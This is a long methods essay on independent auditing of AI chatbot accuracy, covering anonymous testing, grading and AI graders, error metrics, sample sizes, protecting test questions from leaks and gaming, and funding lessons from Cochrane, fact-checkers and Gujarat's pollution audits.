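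Auditors should buy access as ordinary customers and not tell the developer which accounts are theirs. Otherwise the developer could give them a better version. They should also test under the conditions that ordinary users face. Many of the EBU's broadcasters normally block AI companies from their websites, but they lifted the blocks for the test. They also began each prompt by asking the assistant to use their own reporting where possible. Both choices made sense for studying how assistants treat the broadcasters' journalism, but most users would have been asking with the blocks in place and without that instruction.

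For every answer, the auditor should save:

- the full text and links
- the date, time, country and language
- the type of account and any version name on display
- the exact prompt, and whether it opened a new conversation.

Version names are often missing. Copilot and Perplexity offered the EBU's testers only a default setting. ChatGPT's free version ran on GPT-4o when the testers collected the answers in May and June 2025, but had moved to GPT-5 by the time the study was published in October.

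Answers can change even faster than that, as suggested by the title of *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the first report from a new AI benchmark run by the British fact-checking charity Full Fact. An auditor should spread its questions over several days and repeat some of them to see how much the answers vary. It should repeat only a small share, because beyond that new questions are more useful.

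Terms of service can restrict testing, as consumer terms have commonly banned automated collection of answers and attempts to bypass safeguards. Typing questions by hand, as NewsGuard's researchers did for the NPR test, avoids the ban on automation, but at three minutes a question, 2,200 questions would take 110 hours for each system. The auditor should ask developers for written permission to automate, without revealing which accounts it uses, and publish any refusal. It should also get legal advice before using hostile prompts.

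### Grading

Graders need to know whether they are marking whole answers or single statements, because the choice changes the result. NPR cites researchers at Washington University in St. Louis who found that the cited sources did not support about one in nine factual claims in Google's AI Overviews. If each answer makes ten claims, and each claim independently has that chance of lacking support, about 69% of answers will contain at least one unsupported claim, even though only about 11% of claims are unsupported.

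The simplest rule for an accuracy test is to mark whether the system answered the question correctly and count other false statements separately. Full Fact found, for example, that Grok had mistaken footage of a fire in Glasgow for an Iranian missile strike on Tel Aviv. ChatGPT described the clip as a block of flats burning in Tel Aviv in 2024. Without the second count, a grader who checked only for the missile story would have passed ChatGPT's answer, which was also false.

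Written rules with examples help graders agree. The EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (2025) lists eight kinds of accuracy error, including outdated facts, muddled chronology and exaggerated claims. One Copilot answer gave NATO 30 members and correctly cited a 2023 article, but Sweden had joined since. An auditor should mark that answer wrong, because the audit tests answers against the facts on the day they are given, not against their sources.

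The EBU hid the assistants' names from the journalists who graded their answers, and an auditor should do the same. Broadcasters' own teams then checked every significant issue the journalists had reported. This check catches unfair marks against an assistant but is less likely to catch errors the journalists missed.

The share of answers with significant issues ranged from 26% at one broadcaster to 67% at another. Each broadcaster graded only about 120 answers to the shared questions, but chance alone would rarely move its share more than nine points from the 45% average. Assistants may be worse in some languages, or have fewer good sources to draw on. The EBU acknowledges that some journalists may also have graded more strictly. To tell these explanations apart, the auditor needs two people to grade the same answers independently.

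When errors are rare, two graders can agree on most answers while disagreeing about which ones are wrong. Suppose each grader marks five answers out of 100 as wrong, but only two answers are marked wrong by both. They agree on 94 answers, but on only two of the eight that either of them marked wrong. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond what chance would produce, is 0.37 here, where 1 is perfect agreement. The auditor should publish kappa and the raw counts, and have a third person settle disagreements.

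### When an AI does the grading

Grading thousands of answers by hand is slow, so most large tests use an AI grader. Jackson and colleagues chose a Google model because its grades matched those of human graders more closely than the grades from the three other models they tried. The model marked each answer as correct, partly correct, incorrect or not attempted. For example, if the reference answer is 24.8, "25" is partly correct and "28.0" is incorrect.

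Even a good AI grader can distort a low error rate. Suppose a system gets 5% of 2,200 questions wrong, which is 110 answers, and the grader catches 90% of those but wrongly fails 2% of the correct answers. It will report 99 real errors and 42 false ones, for an error rate of 6.4%. About 30% of the reported errors will be correct answers that the grader marked wrong.

If the auditor knows how often the grader makes each kind of mistake, it can correct the total:

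true error rate = (reported rate − share of correct answers failed) ÷ (1 − share of correct answers failed − share of wrong answers missed)

In the example, that is (6.4% − 2%) ÷ 0.88, or 5%. The correction is only as accurate as the estimates it uses. It also doesn't work if the grader's error rates differ between systems. A grader that wrongly fails 1% of one system's correct answers and 3% of another's would create a gap of about two points between equally accurate systems. This could happen if the grader is biased toward a certain style, or toward answers from its own developer's models.

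In *Best Practice*, from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, government bodies from nine countries and the EU advise evaluators to check automated scoring against human judgements on a representative sample. They also warn that automation leads testers to favour whatever a machine can score easily. Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources notes in *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026) that the guidance does not cover building new tests or interpreting results. An accuracy auditor will therefore have to work out much of its method itself.

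To check the AI grader, people can regrade every answer it marked wrong and a random sample of those it marked right. In the example, that means 141 answers and perhaps 300 more for each system. The people regrading shouldn't know what the AI grader decided. If they find no errors among the 300, the auditor can be 95% confident that the AI grader missed errors in fewer than about 1% of the answers it passed. The auditor should repeat the check for each system and whenever it changes the AI grader.

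### How the measure changes the verdict

Suppose an auditor gives two systems the same 100 questions. System A gets 60 right and 24 wrong, and abstains on 16. System B gets 40 right and 6 wrong, and abstains on 54.

| Measure | Formula | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | right ÷ all questions | 60% | 40% |
| Error rate | wrong ÷ all questions | 24% | 6% |
| Errors among answers given | wrong ÷ (right + wrong) | 29% | 13% |
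| Hallucination rate | wrong ÷ (wrong + abstained) | 60% | 10% |
| Net score | (right − wrong) ÷ all questions × 100 | 36 | 34 |

Where graders allow partly correct answers, Artificial Analysis adds them to the bottom of the hallucination rate but not to the top.

System A has higher accuracy and a slightly better net score, while System B does better on every other measure. The net score subtracts as much for a wrong answer as it adds for a right one. B overtakes A if the penalty for a wrong answer is more than about 1.1 times the credit for a right one. A suitable penalty may be lower than that for film trivia, but it is surely far higher for drug doses.

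The hallucination rate shows how a system behaves when it doesn't know the answer, but it is a poor headline measure. A system that gets 95 questions right and 5 wrong, and never abstains, has a hallucination rate of 100%. Claude Fable 5.2's scores imply a rate of roughly 57%, even though it gets only about 12% of the questions wrong. In earlier results from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*, MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model, had the lowest rate, 1%, presumably because it declined to answer most questions.

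An auditor should report the error rate first and always print the accuracy and abstention rates next to it. A system that never answered would get a perfect score if it were judged on error rate alone.

NewsGuard reported in *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) that the share of chatbot responses repeating false claims rose from 18% in August 2024 to 35% in August 2025. Over the same period, refusals fell from 31% to zero. The remaining responses, which debunked the claims, rose from 51% to 65%. Both shares rose because the chatbots had stopped declining to answer.

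On these numbers, the error rate nearly doubled, accuracy rose by 14 points, and the hallucination rate rose from 37% to 100%. The net score fell only slightly, from 33 to 30. Whether the chatbots got worse depends on how much harm a false answer does compared with a refusal. On news topics, where a refusal sends people to look elsewhere, NewsGuard's conclusion that they got worse seems reasonable to me.

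### How many questions are enough

A test covers only a sample of possible questions, so every rate needs a margin of error. For a rate p measured on n independent questions, the 95% margin is about 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). If a chatbot fails on 28% of 30 prompts, the margin is 16 points either way, so its true failure rate could be from 12% to 44%.

NewsGuard's 30 prompts cover only ten claims, with three wordings of each, so the results are not independent. A chatbot that repeats a false claim in response to one wording will often repeat it in response to the others. If the correlation between wordings is 0.5, the variance of the estimated error rate doubles (1 + 2 × 0.5), and 30 prompts give only as much precision as 15 independent ones. The margin of error grows to about 23 percentage points.

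Rankings of individual chatbots are unreliable when each is tested on only 30 prompts. Euronews (2025) listed NewsGuard's failure rates for August 2025, which ranged from 10% for Claude to 57% for Inflection's Pi, with Gemini at 17%. On 30 prompts, that is 3 failures for Claude, 5 for Gemini and 17 for Pi. The gap between Claude and Pi is probably real, but the two-answer gap between Claude and Gemini could be due to chance.

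Averaging over ten chatbots reduces the margin of error less than it seems to, because they all get the same ten claims. If answers about the same claim correlate at even 0.2 across chatbots and wordings, the margin of error on the change between August 2024 and August 2025 is about 18 points, roughly the size of the 17-point rise from 18% to 35%. NewsGuard may have picked harder claims in the second year, which could explain the rise, but the chatbots also stopped refusing to answer, and that change is too large to explain this way.

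Telling good systems apart takes many more questions. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between error rates p₁ and p₂, at the usual 5% significance level, an auditor needs about this many questions for each system:

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Distinguishing error rates of 5% and 7% takes roughly 2,200 questions per system if each system gets its own random sample. If both answer the same questions, the auditor only has to compare the questions that one system gets right and the other gets wrong. For example, if both systems miss the same 3% of questions, the better one misses another 2% and the worse one another 4%, about 1,200 questions are enough. Using the same questions also avoids the risk that one system happens to get an easier set.

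Error rates for individual subjects are less precise than the overall rate. If 2,200 questions are split evenly over ten subjects, each subject has 220, and an error rate of 5% in one subject has a margin of error of about three percentage points. Ranking eleven systems means comparing 55 pairs. Even if all eleven were equally accurate, about three pairs would look significantly different by chance at the 5% significance level. The auditor should use a stricter threshold for these comparisons and list systems it can't separate as tied.

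## Publishing the method without giving away the test

Outsiders can trust an error rate more if they can repeat the test, and they need the questions to repeat it exactly. But once the questions are public, developers can train their systems on them, either on purpose or by accident when they collect web pages that contain them. A low error rate then shows little about how a system handles questions it hasn't seen.

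### How Cochrane and the fact-checkers open their work

A Cochrane team must publish its protocol before it begins the full review, as Curtin University's *Develop and register your protocol* explains. The protocol sets out the question, which studies count and how the team will analyse them. Teams must also name in advance any subgroups they will compare, such as older patients, and keep the number small. A team that tries twenty subgroups after seeing the data will probably find, by chance alone, one that seems to benefit. Cochrane labels each of its 75 standards for conducting a review "mandatory" or "highly desirable", and teams must justify any departure from a mandatory one.

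Teams that publish a protocol still change their plans. *Assessing the magnitude of changes from protocol to publication* compared 97 Cochrane reviews from 2018, and 97 reviews published elsewhere, with their protocols. In 55% of the Cochrane reviews and 67% of the others, the team had changed which patients, treatments, comparisons, outcomes or types of study it planned to cover. The Cochrane teams failed to report 43% of their changes, and the other teams failed to report 96%. The researchers could count the unreported changes only because the protocols were public. An auditor should publish its protocol too, and list every departure from it next to the results.

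Cochrane now also checks its published reviews for studies that journals have since retracted. It adds a warning note to each affected review, asks the reviewers to work out how much the retracted study matters, and may retract the whole review. It has no fixed threshold for retracting a review because the people drafting the policy couldn't agree on one. Some would have retracted a review if 15% of its data came from a retracted study, while others wanted more than 50%. Reviewers can't simply delete the study and republish, because the new date would suggest that they had also searched for newer evidence. For the same reason, an auditor that corrects an old score should print both the test date and the correction date.

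The IFCN requires fact-checkers to give their sources in enough detail for readers to repeat the check, unless that would endanger a source. They must also publish their method, correct mistakes openly and try to make sure that people who saw the original see the correction. Publishing the method doesn't alter what fact-checkers are checking, because the politician has already made the claim. Cochrane can likewise publish a protocol without changing how a drug works. AI developers, however, can change their systems in response to the test.

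### What happens to questions that get out

After its test of foreign propaganda, NPR shared failed queries with Microsoft, and those queries no longer produce an AI summary in Bing. Google said that updates had already changed some of its responses. If NPR repeated the test with the same queries, Bing would have fewer failures even if Microsoft had done nothing about other false stories. To find out whether a fix is general, a tester has to ask about stories the company hasn't seen.

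Suppose a chatbot gets 110 of 2,200 questions wrong, an error rate of 5%, and the auditor sends the developer all 110. If the developer corrects only those answers, the chatbot's error rate on the same test will fall to 0% next year, while its users will still see errors 5% of the time.

Publishing the evidence can also improve a model's answers without any patching. Morgan Wack and others found that fact-checking articles may greatly improve a model's answers on the claims they cover once the articles enter its training data. This is a good reason for the auditor to publish questions it no longer uses.

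*What information should AI evaluators share?*, guidance from Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (which houses the Canadian AI Safety Institute), recommends holding back part of every test set. It warns that withholding only a small part is not enough, because developers can use the released questions to generate thousands of similar ones for training. Evaluators still disagree about how much to withhold. Some put a unique marker, called a "canary string", in published test data to detect whether a model has trained on it, but the department doubts that anyone can reliably keep public material out of training sets.

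Even an auditor that publishes nothing gradually reveals its questions, because every question it types into a chatbot goes to the developer's servers, where staff could look for it in the logs. Buying access through ordinary accounts makes the questions harder to find, but the auditor should still assume that they become less useful as tests the more it uses them.

### Testing 27 versions and keeping the best

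Developers can also game a test without seeing the questions. Chatbot Arena is a public leaderboard where visitors type a prompt, get answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into a score for each model, much like a chess rating. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) reports that some developers had tested many unreleased versions there and published only the score of the one they chose. Meta had 27 private versions on the site in the month before it released Llama 4, and Google had 10 between January and March 2025.

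Picking the best of several scores inflates the result, because every score is partly luck. To show this, the researchers entered two identical copies of one model. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. Two slightly different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, and nine models ranked between them.

LMArena, which runs the site, disputes much of this. In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, it points out that the margins of error for the identical copies overlap, so the gap is ordinary noise. That's true, but a developer who can choose among scores benefits from that noise. LMArena also says that its testing policy had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could enter as many versions as the site had room for.

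The size of the advantage is less clear. Singh and colleagues report a simulated gain of about 100 points from ten versions in one passage, and about 50 points from twenty in another. LMArena objects that they chose the spread of scores in the simulation arbitrarily. It estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, which shrinks to nothing as new votes arrive. The best of 27 identical models would on average score about two standard errors too high, or roughly 20 points if the margins on the identical copies are 95% intervals. More votes would reduce that gain, so LMArena's figure is plausible for models with 3,000 votes and too low for models with fewer.

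Both the researchers and LMArena had a stake in the dispute. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which enters its own models on the leaderboard, as their paper acknowledges. The researchers asked LMArena to publish every score, including those of private versions, and to cap the number of versions, for example at three per developer at a time. LMArena promised that if a developer had tested more than ten versions in parallel, it would mark the score "provisional" until it had 2,000 fresh votes. It did not agree to publish the scores of versions that developers never release.

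The leaderboard also gave developers data they could train on. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI and Google each received about a fifth of its data, while 83 open-weight models, which anyone can download, together received 30%. When the researchers raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70%, its win rate on a related test rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. LMArena replies that this test used a fixed set of 500 questions and an AI judge, so the result may not carry over to human votes.

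An accuracy test has the same weakness. Suppose a developer has ten versions of a chatbot, all with a true error rate of 5%, and the auditor tests each on its own random set of 2,200 questions. The best would show an error rate of about 4.3% by chance. The auditor should therefore test only products that the public can already use, and publish every result.

### The FrontierMath dispute

In November 2024 Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, announced FrontierMath, a set of very hard, unpublished mathematics problems. Epoch AI said that models of the time solved less than 2% of them. On 20 December OpenAI announced that its new model o3 had solved about 25%. Epoch AI publicly acknowledged that OpenAI had supported the work only after that announcement.

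A post on the forum LessWrong, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, complained that many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems hadn't known about the funding. Most had believed that only Epoch would use their work, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* then explained that OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. OpenAI also had the solutions, except those to a set of 50 problems that Epoch was still finalizing and would share without solutions.

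Epoch's explanations were not entirely consistent. Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch replied on LessWrong that the contract had "specifically prevented" the group from disclosing who was paying. Epoch later stated that it could have told the mathematicians that an AI company was the sponsor, but needed OpenAI's permission to name it publicly. Besiroglu also described the held-back set as if it existed, while Epoch's lead mathematician said the team was still developing it. In *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech*, the economist Paul Romer called the messaging about this set "muddled".

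OpenAI had verbally promised not to train on the problems. Commenters on LessWrong pointed out that a company can benefit from a test without training on it. It can run every draft model on the problems and keep whichever changes raise the score, much as developers could on Chatbot Arena.

The held-back problems provide some evidence on whether OpenAI gained an advantage. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that on the three easier tiers, the OpenAI model GPT-5.4 Pro solved 52% of the problems whose solutions OpenAI had and 42% of the held-back ones. On the hardest tier, it solved 25% and 55% respectively. Neither difference is statistically significant. The easier tiers had only 53 held-back problems, so the ten-point gap has a margin of error of about 15 points, and the comparison could easily miss a real advantage.

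Epoch promised to tell future contributors and the public who was funding the work and who would have access to it. In its report on GPT-5.4, Epoch states exactly how many problems and solutions OpenAI can see, which is a good example for an auditor to follow.

Secrecy probably also delayed the discovery of many errors in FrontierMath, because outside mathematicians could not see the problems. In May 2026, Epoch AI announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. In June, the group corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the total, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. It kept the old version available and published a log of the changes.

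### Running a round

An auditor can let outsiders check a private test by releasing it in parts. The procedure proposed here starts with a protocol that reveals none of the questions, which the auditor publishes before collecting any answers. The Canadian department wants evaluators to state the test's purpose, the method, the exact product and settings tested, the margins of error and any conflicts of interest. The method includes the marking rules and, if an AI does the grading, its version and instructions.

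The auditor then commits itself to the questions by publishing a cryptographic fingerprint of each one. It runs the question and its reference answer through a hash function, which turns any text into a short string of characters, and posts the string on a dated public page. Changing one comma produces a completely different string, and there should be no practical way to recover the text from the string. When the auditor later releases a question, anyone can put the text through the same function and confirm that the auditor didn't alter it after seeing the systems' answers.

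Each text also needs a long random code, which the auditor keeps secret until it releases the question. Without the code, a developer could guess likely questions, compute their fingerprints and look for matches. If a reference answer changes, as it would for "Who is the current Prime Minister of Canada?", the auditor posts a new fingerprint before the next test. The auditor must report a result for every fingerprint it posts. Otherwise it could post 5,000, test them all and report only the 2,200 whose results it preferred.

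After each round, the auditor retires some of the questions and publishes them with every system's answers and grades. It should choose these questions by public lottery so that it can't keep its worst ones hidden. Outsiders can then use the random sample to judge the whole test.

An outside custodian, such as a university or a public measurement institute, holds a full copy of the questions and saved answers. It picks its own random sample and grades it without seeing the auditor's marks. The Canadian guidance suggests that impartial third parties are well suited to keeping private test sets.

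Developers get a fixed period to contest errors, but they see only the retired questions. The auditor publishes on the planned date whether or not developers respond. Under a similar IFCN rule, fact-checkers try to contact the person who made a claim but needn't wait indefinitely for a reply.

Under the Canadian guidance, developers would get detailed findings, including weaknesses, so that they can fix them. An accuracy auditor can do much of this without revealing its questions by describing patterns of error, for example that a chatbot often gets children's doses wrong. If an answer could kill someone, the auditor should tell the developer immediately and retire the question.

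### One year in numbers

Suppose the auditor tests ten systems on 2,200 questions and replaces a quarter of the questions each year.

| Month | Work | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| January | Publish the protocol and fingerprints | 1,650 old questions and 550 new ones |
| February and March | Collect and grade the answers | 22,000 answers |
| April | Custodian grades its sample | 200 answers per system, 2,000 in all |
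| May | Hold the lottery and give developers three weeks to contest | 550 questions |
| June | Publish the scores, retired questions, challenges and rulings | 550 questions, 5,500 answers |
| July to December | Write and check replacements | 550 questions |

A question would last four rounds on average, though one in ten would still be in use after eight. The auditor may want to retire those early.

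Suppose developers contest 40 of the 550 reference answers, and independent experts find that 11 are wrong. At that rate of 2%, about 33 of the 1,650 reference answers still secret are probably wrong too, though the number could be anywhere from 14 to 52. A system that answered every question correctly would appear to have an error rate of about 2%. The auditor should remove the 11 questions, recalculate the scores and have the custodian check the remaining reference answers. The protocol should also say how many wrong reference answers would delay publication, so that the auditor doesn't have to decide this during a dispute.

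Developers have no reason to contest a mistake that makes their own system look right. But all ten developers see the same 550 questions, so a rival that lost a mark because of it has a reason to object.

New questions also help detect leaks. Suppose one system gets 3% of the old questions wrong and 6% of the new ones. The gap has a margin of error of about two points, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. If the other nine systems show the same gap, the new questions are probably just harder. If they don't, the developer has probably seen some of the old questions, and the auditor should use 6% as that system's headline figure. The error rate across all questions, 3.75%, would understate the errors that users see.

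### Naming companies or publishing averages

NewsGuard usually published only the average for all the chatbots it tested, but in September 2025 it named them. In NewsGuard's *One-Year AI Audit Progress Report* (2025), its chief operating officer, Matt Skibinski, says the company had kept results anonymous "to encourage collaboration with the platforms" but that the stakes had become too high. NewsGuard added that a year of audits had given it enough data on each company.

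Anonymity may make developers more willing to explain errors, since the explanations won't appear next to a bad score, and it gives them less reason to game the test. Reporting averages also avoids ranking products on a single month's 30 prompts, but pooling twelve months of prompts would have cut NewsGuard's margin of error from 23 points to about seven, enough to separate the best chatbots from the worst.

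An average across products is of little use to a hospital or library choosing between them. NewsGuard's average, for example, didn't show that Pi did far worse than Claude. An average also gives the worst developer little reason to improve, since outsiders can't tell which one it is. An auditor that buys access as an ordinary customer depends much less on developers' goodwill than NewsGuard thought it did.

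The auditor should therefore name every product it tests, with the version, the date and the margin of error. The one exception is a pilot round. A new auditor will make mistakes in its reference answers, perhaps many, and it would be unfair to attach company names to scores based on them. It can publish only averages for the pilot, provided it announces beforehand that the next round will name every product.

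## Choosing who pays

Anyone who funds an accuracy auditor could try to influence its scores or stop paying. Fact-checkers and Cochrane both have rules against influence, but those rules did not protect them when a large funder left.

### Contracts with a platform

In 2016 Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, began paying independent fact-checkers to review posts on its platforms. In January 2025 it announced it would end the programme in the United States. The International Fact-Checking Network's *State of the Fact-Checkers Report 2025* (2026) covers 141 organisations in 71 countries. Meta's programme supplied an average of 34.3% of their revenue in 2025, down from 45.5% in 2024. TikTok's share fell from 11.9% to 5.1%. Revenue fell at 45.3% of the organisations, and 38.3% cut full-time staff. More than half (56.9%) got at least half their income from a single source, and 76% called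 themselves financially vulnerable or in crisis.

The figure for Meta is probably too high. The eleven averages for 2025 add up to 128%, although each organisation's shares had to total 100%. If an organisation left a source blank, the survey team may have excluded it from that source's average. Judging by what Meta's partners said about their dependence on the programme, the average across all organisations was nearer 30%. These averages also give a two-person organisation the same weight as a large newsroom.

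Most fact-checkers have survived so far. *At GlobalFact 2026, fact-checkers report challenges, resilience* (Jacobson, 2026) cites a Duke University census that found 30 closures and 10 openings in 2025. By mid-2026, 437 fact-checking organisations were active, only 27 fewer than at the 2024 peak. But some had to find new partners quickly. *Global fact-checkers soldier on despite funding cuts* (Francisco, 2026) reports that the Mongolian Fact-Checking Center, which had depended mainly on Meta, began working with government bodies and private companies, including on a project with the police about scams. Its founder says it has protected its editorial independence, but a fact-checker that needs the police as a partner may find it harder to check what the police say.

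Many of the fact-checking programmes that Meta funds outside the United States were still running in June 2026. In September Meta began testing Community Notes in 16 Spanish-speaking countries in Latin America. Volunteers write notes on misleading posts, and Meta publishes a note only if people with differing views find it helpful. According to Bell's *Meta is testing Community Notes in Latin America. Fact checkers are worried* (2026), Meta has suggested that its work with fact-checkers could end. The Straits Times reports in *Oversight board asks Meta not to replace fact-checking with Community Notes* (2026) that Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's content decisions, urged it to keep both systems.

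Meta hasn't shown that the replacement, Community Notes, works. In the United States, 1.4 million contributors have produced about 50,000 published notes, or one for every 28 contributors. Mündges (2026) argues in *Meta Brings Community Notes to LatAm Without Showing What Success Looks Like* that such totals are poor evidence of effectiveness.

Regulators can sometimes keep a platform involved. Under EU pressure, Meta and TikTok agreed in August 2026 to fact-check misinformation about Spain's border at Ceuta, where a surge in July had left nearly 100 people dead (Stanciuc, 2026, *Meta and TikTok agree to fact-check border content after Ceuta tragedy*). An agreement limited to a single crisis is a poor basis for paying an audit body's staff.

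An accuracy auditor under contract to a developer would be in a weaker position than these fact-checkers, because it would be judging the developer's own product, while they judged posts by Meta's users.

### Public grants without industry money

Cochrane adopted its first ban on commercial funding of reviews in 2004, after a debate about whether to accept drug companies' money. Its reviewers needed funds, and many worked unpaid. Critics feared that industry money would slant the reviews' conclusions.

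There is some evidence that who pays for a review affects its conclusions. The study *Industry-supported meta-analyses compared with meta-analyses with non-profit or no support* found that 40% of industry-supported meta-analyses, which combine the results of several studies, recommended the experimental drug without reservation, compared with 22% of the others. That gap could be due to chance, but the same researchers had earlier found a significant difference between reviews closely matched by drug and disease. The industry-supported reviews were also of lower methodological quality on average.

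*Commercial Sponsorship Policy* (Farquhar, Hill and colleagues, 2014) sets out a later version of the ban, parts of which Cochrane has since replaced. Companies with a possible stake in a review's findings could not pay for it, though a bank with no such stake could. Just as important, no funder, public or private, could interfere with a review's design or conduct, or delay or prevent its publication. An accuracy auditor should copy these limits on funders into every grant agreement.

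The definition of a stake would need to be wider, however. It would have to cover a developer's investors and its suppliers of chips and computing, who benefit from good scores, as well as any publisher suing the developer over copyright, who may benefit from bad ones.

Some critics inside Cochrane wanted stricter rules. Peter Gøtzsche, a co-founder, agreed that the review groups needed more money but said it "should come from governments", as quoted in *Moral entrepreneurship, the power‐knowledge nexus, and the Cochrane “crisis”*. Much of the money already came from governments. Government agencies are prominent among the top funders in *Analysis of Cochrane systematic reviews*, which covers 1998 to 2024, and Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Research (NIHR) was a major contributor.

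In August 2021 the NIHR told Cochrane's British review groups that the health department would end all their funding in March 2023, at a break point in the contract. Cochrane thanked the funder for the long notice and started redesigning how it produces reviews. Despite the notice, 19 of the 52 groups that produced Cochrane's reviews closed in March 2023, according to a *Nature* article quoted in *News from Cochrane* (Kalliope, 2018), a long-running forum thread.

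Cochrane UK, the organisation's oldest geographic group, had a separate NIHR contract that ran until March 2024. It looked for a new funder and host but closed when the contract ended. Its blog, Evidently Cochrane, also closed, after more than 11 years and almost 700 posts.

The ban on industry money worked, but Cochrane had come to depend too heavily on one government for funding. The British groups looked like separate organisations with separate awards, but a single decision ended all the awards. An auditor should therefore treat all the agencies of one government as a single funder.

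### Selling standards and services

Standards bodies such as ISO and its national members also earn income by selling copies of their standards, which spreads the cost over thousands of buyers. But people may then have to pay to read rules they are expected to follow.

In March 2024 the EU's Court of Justice ruled against the European Commission in a case about free access to four harmonised standards, mostly on toy safety. Two nonprofits, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, had asked the Commission for access. European standards bodies write harmonised standards at the Commission's request, and a manufacturer that follows one gets a legal presumption that its product meets the matching EU requirements. The court held that these standards form part of EU law and that an overriding public interest justified disclosing them. It did not decide whether copyright can protect them.

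An auditor that charged for access to the error rates it measured could run into the same problem. If a government began requiring hospitals to buy only tools below a certain error rate, the public would have a strong claim to see the scores and the marking rules for free. A paywall would also hide the scores from most people who use chatbots.

The auditor could sell additional work instead. A group of hospitals might pay for a test on its own kinds of records, or a library service for staff training. In June 2026, Peter Erdelyi, a media executive in Budapest, suggested that fact-checkers sell similar services, including misinformation monitoring for insurers and guides for pharmacists. Jacobson reports that only two or three of the 20 organisations Erdelyi had studied survived on donations alone, and that two of those were developing paid products.

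The audit body should not sell advice to developers. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron and $27 million for consulting for it, according to Brundage and colleagues. The firm was checking work it had helped to design, and a harsh audit would have put both fees at risk. An accuracy auditor that coached a developer on reducing errors would have the same problem when it next tested that developer's chatbot.

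Certification fees are also risky. Testing laboratories and certifiers commonly charge the manufacturer whose product they assess. The fee may be due whether the product passes or fails, but the manufacturer chooses who assesses its next product, which can give certifiers a reason to be lenient.

### What happened when Gujarat changed who paid

The best evidence on having auditees pay their auditors comes from pollution audits in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Since 1996, factories there with high pollution potential have had to send the state regulator a yearly report from an outside auditor. Under the original scheme, each factory chose and paid its own auditor. As safeguards, an audit firm could work for the same factory for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off auditors who filed false reports.

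In practice, the reports were often worthless. *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that factories paid about $480 for an audit on average, while taking and analysing the samples properly would have cost about $800 at a typical textile plant. Many auditors were evidently skipping measurements and making up the results.

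The researchers worked with the regulator on a two-year experiment covering 473 factories around Ahmedabad and Surat. They left 240 factories under the old system and placed 233, chosen at random, under a new one with four changes:

- The researchers assigned auditors to factories at random.
- A central pool paid the auditors a flat fee of about $900, enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
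- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. The researchers called these visits backchecks.
- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the backchecks. The most accurate half earned about $1,050 per audit and the least accurate quarter about $700.

Late in the second year, the colleges also made surprise visits to some factories under the old system. This let the researchers compare what auditors reported with what the colleges measured in both groups.

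| Result, late in year two | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' soot and dust readings just below the legal limit | 73% | 39% |
| Colleges' soot and dust readings in the same range | 19% | 14% |
| Excess of compliant readings in auditors' reports, all pollutants | 29 points | 5 points |

"Just below" means between 75% and 100% of the limit. Under the old system, auditors reported only 7% of their soot and dust readings as above the limit, while the colleges found 59% above it. The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%, though the 39% in the table suggests that some auditors were still understating pollution.

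Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported many more violations when the pool paid them, so the improvement was not due to better auditors.

The factories then polluted less. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, published by J-PAL, the research network the four economists belong to, puts the reduction at 28%. The reduction came mainly from the dirtiest factories, and the estimate depends partly on a few extreme readings in the comparison group. Capping these readings shrank the estimate by between a third and almost a half. The researchers thought the readings were genuine because the same factories had long records of violations.

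The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. The regulator rarely imposed its harshest penalties on factories slightly over the limit. It threatened to close factories or cut off their utilities in more than 70% of cases where a reading was over ten times the limit, so the worst polluters faced the greatest risk from an honest audit.

Duflo and colleagues tested the four changes as a package, so they could not tell which mattered most. The pollution that auditors reported jumped when the bonus began, which is some evidence that the bonus had an effect, but that comparison was not randomised. The changes also seem to depend on each other. Without backchecks, an auditor could take the higher fee and still invent the readings. If auditors were backchecked but not randomly assigned, those with a reputation for leniency would still win business.

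Gujarat adopted random assignment across the state in 2015. Software now picks the auditor and the factory pays a fixed price, whereas in the experiment the researchers had raised the money for the pool. The audited party can apparently pay as long as it cannot influence the choice of auditor or the price, although nobody has tested that version in a randomised trial.

Conditions in Gujarat were also unusually favourable. 3ie, a nonprofit that helped fund the research, points to court oversight of pollution control, active citizens and broad agreement that the old system had failed. The regulator had been involved from the start.

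### How much of this applies to AI

The central pool and the backchecks are the easiest parts to adapt. The outside custodian proposed earlier would do the colleges' job by regrading a random sample of answers. It would have an advantage over them, because a saved chatbot answer stays the same, while a factory's emissions can change between visits. The custodian would regrade 200 of each system's 2,200 answers, or 9%, compared with 20% in Gujarat. That should still be enough to spot a pattern of lenient grading, because precision depends mainly on the number of answers regraded, not on their share of the total.

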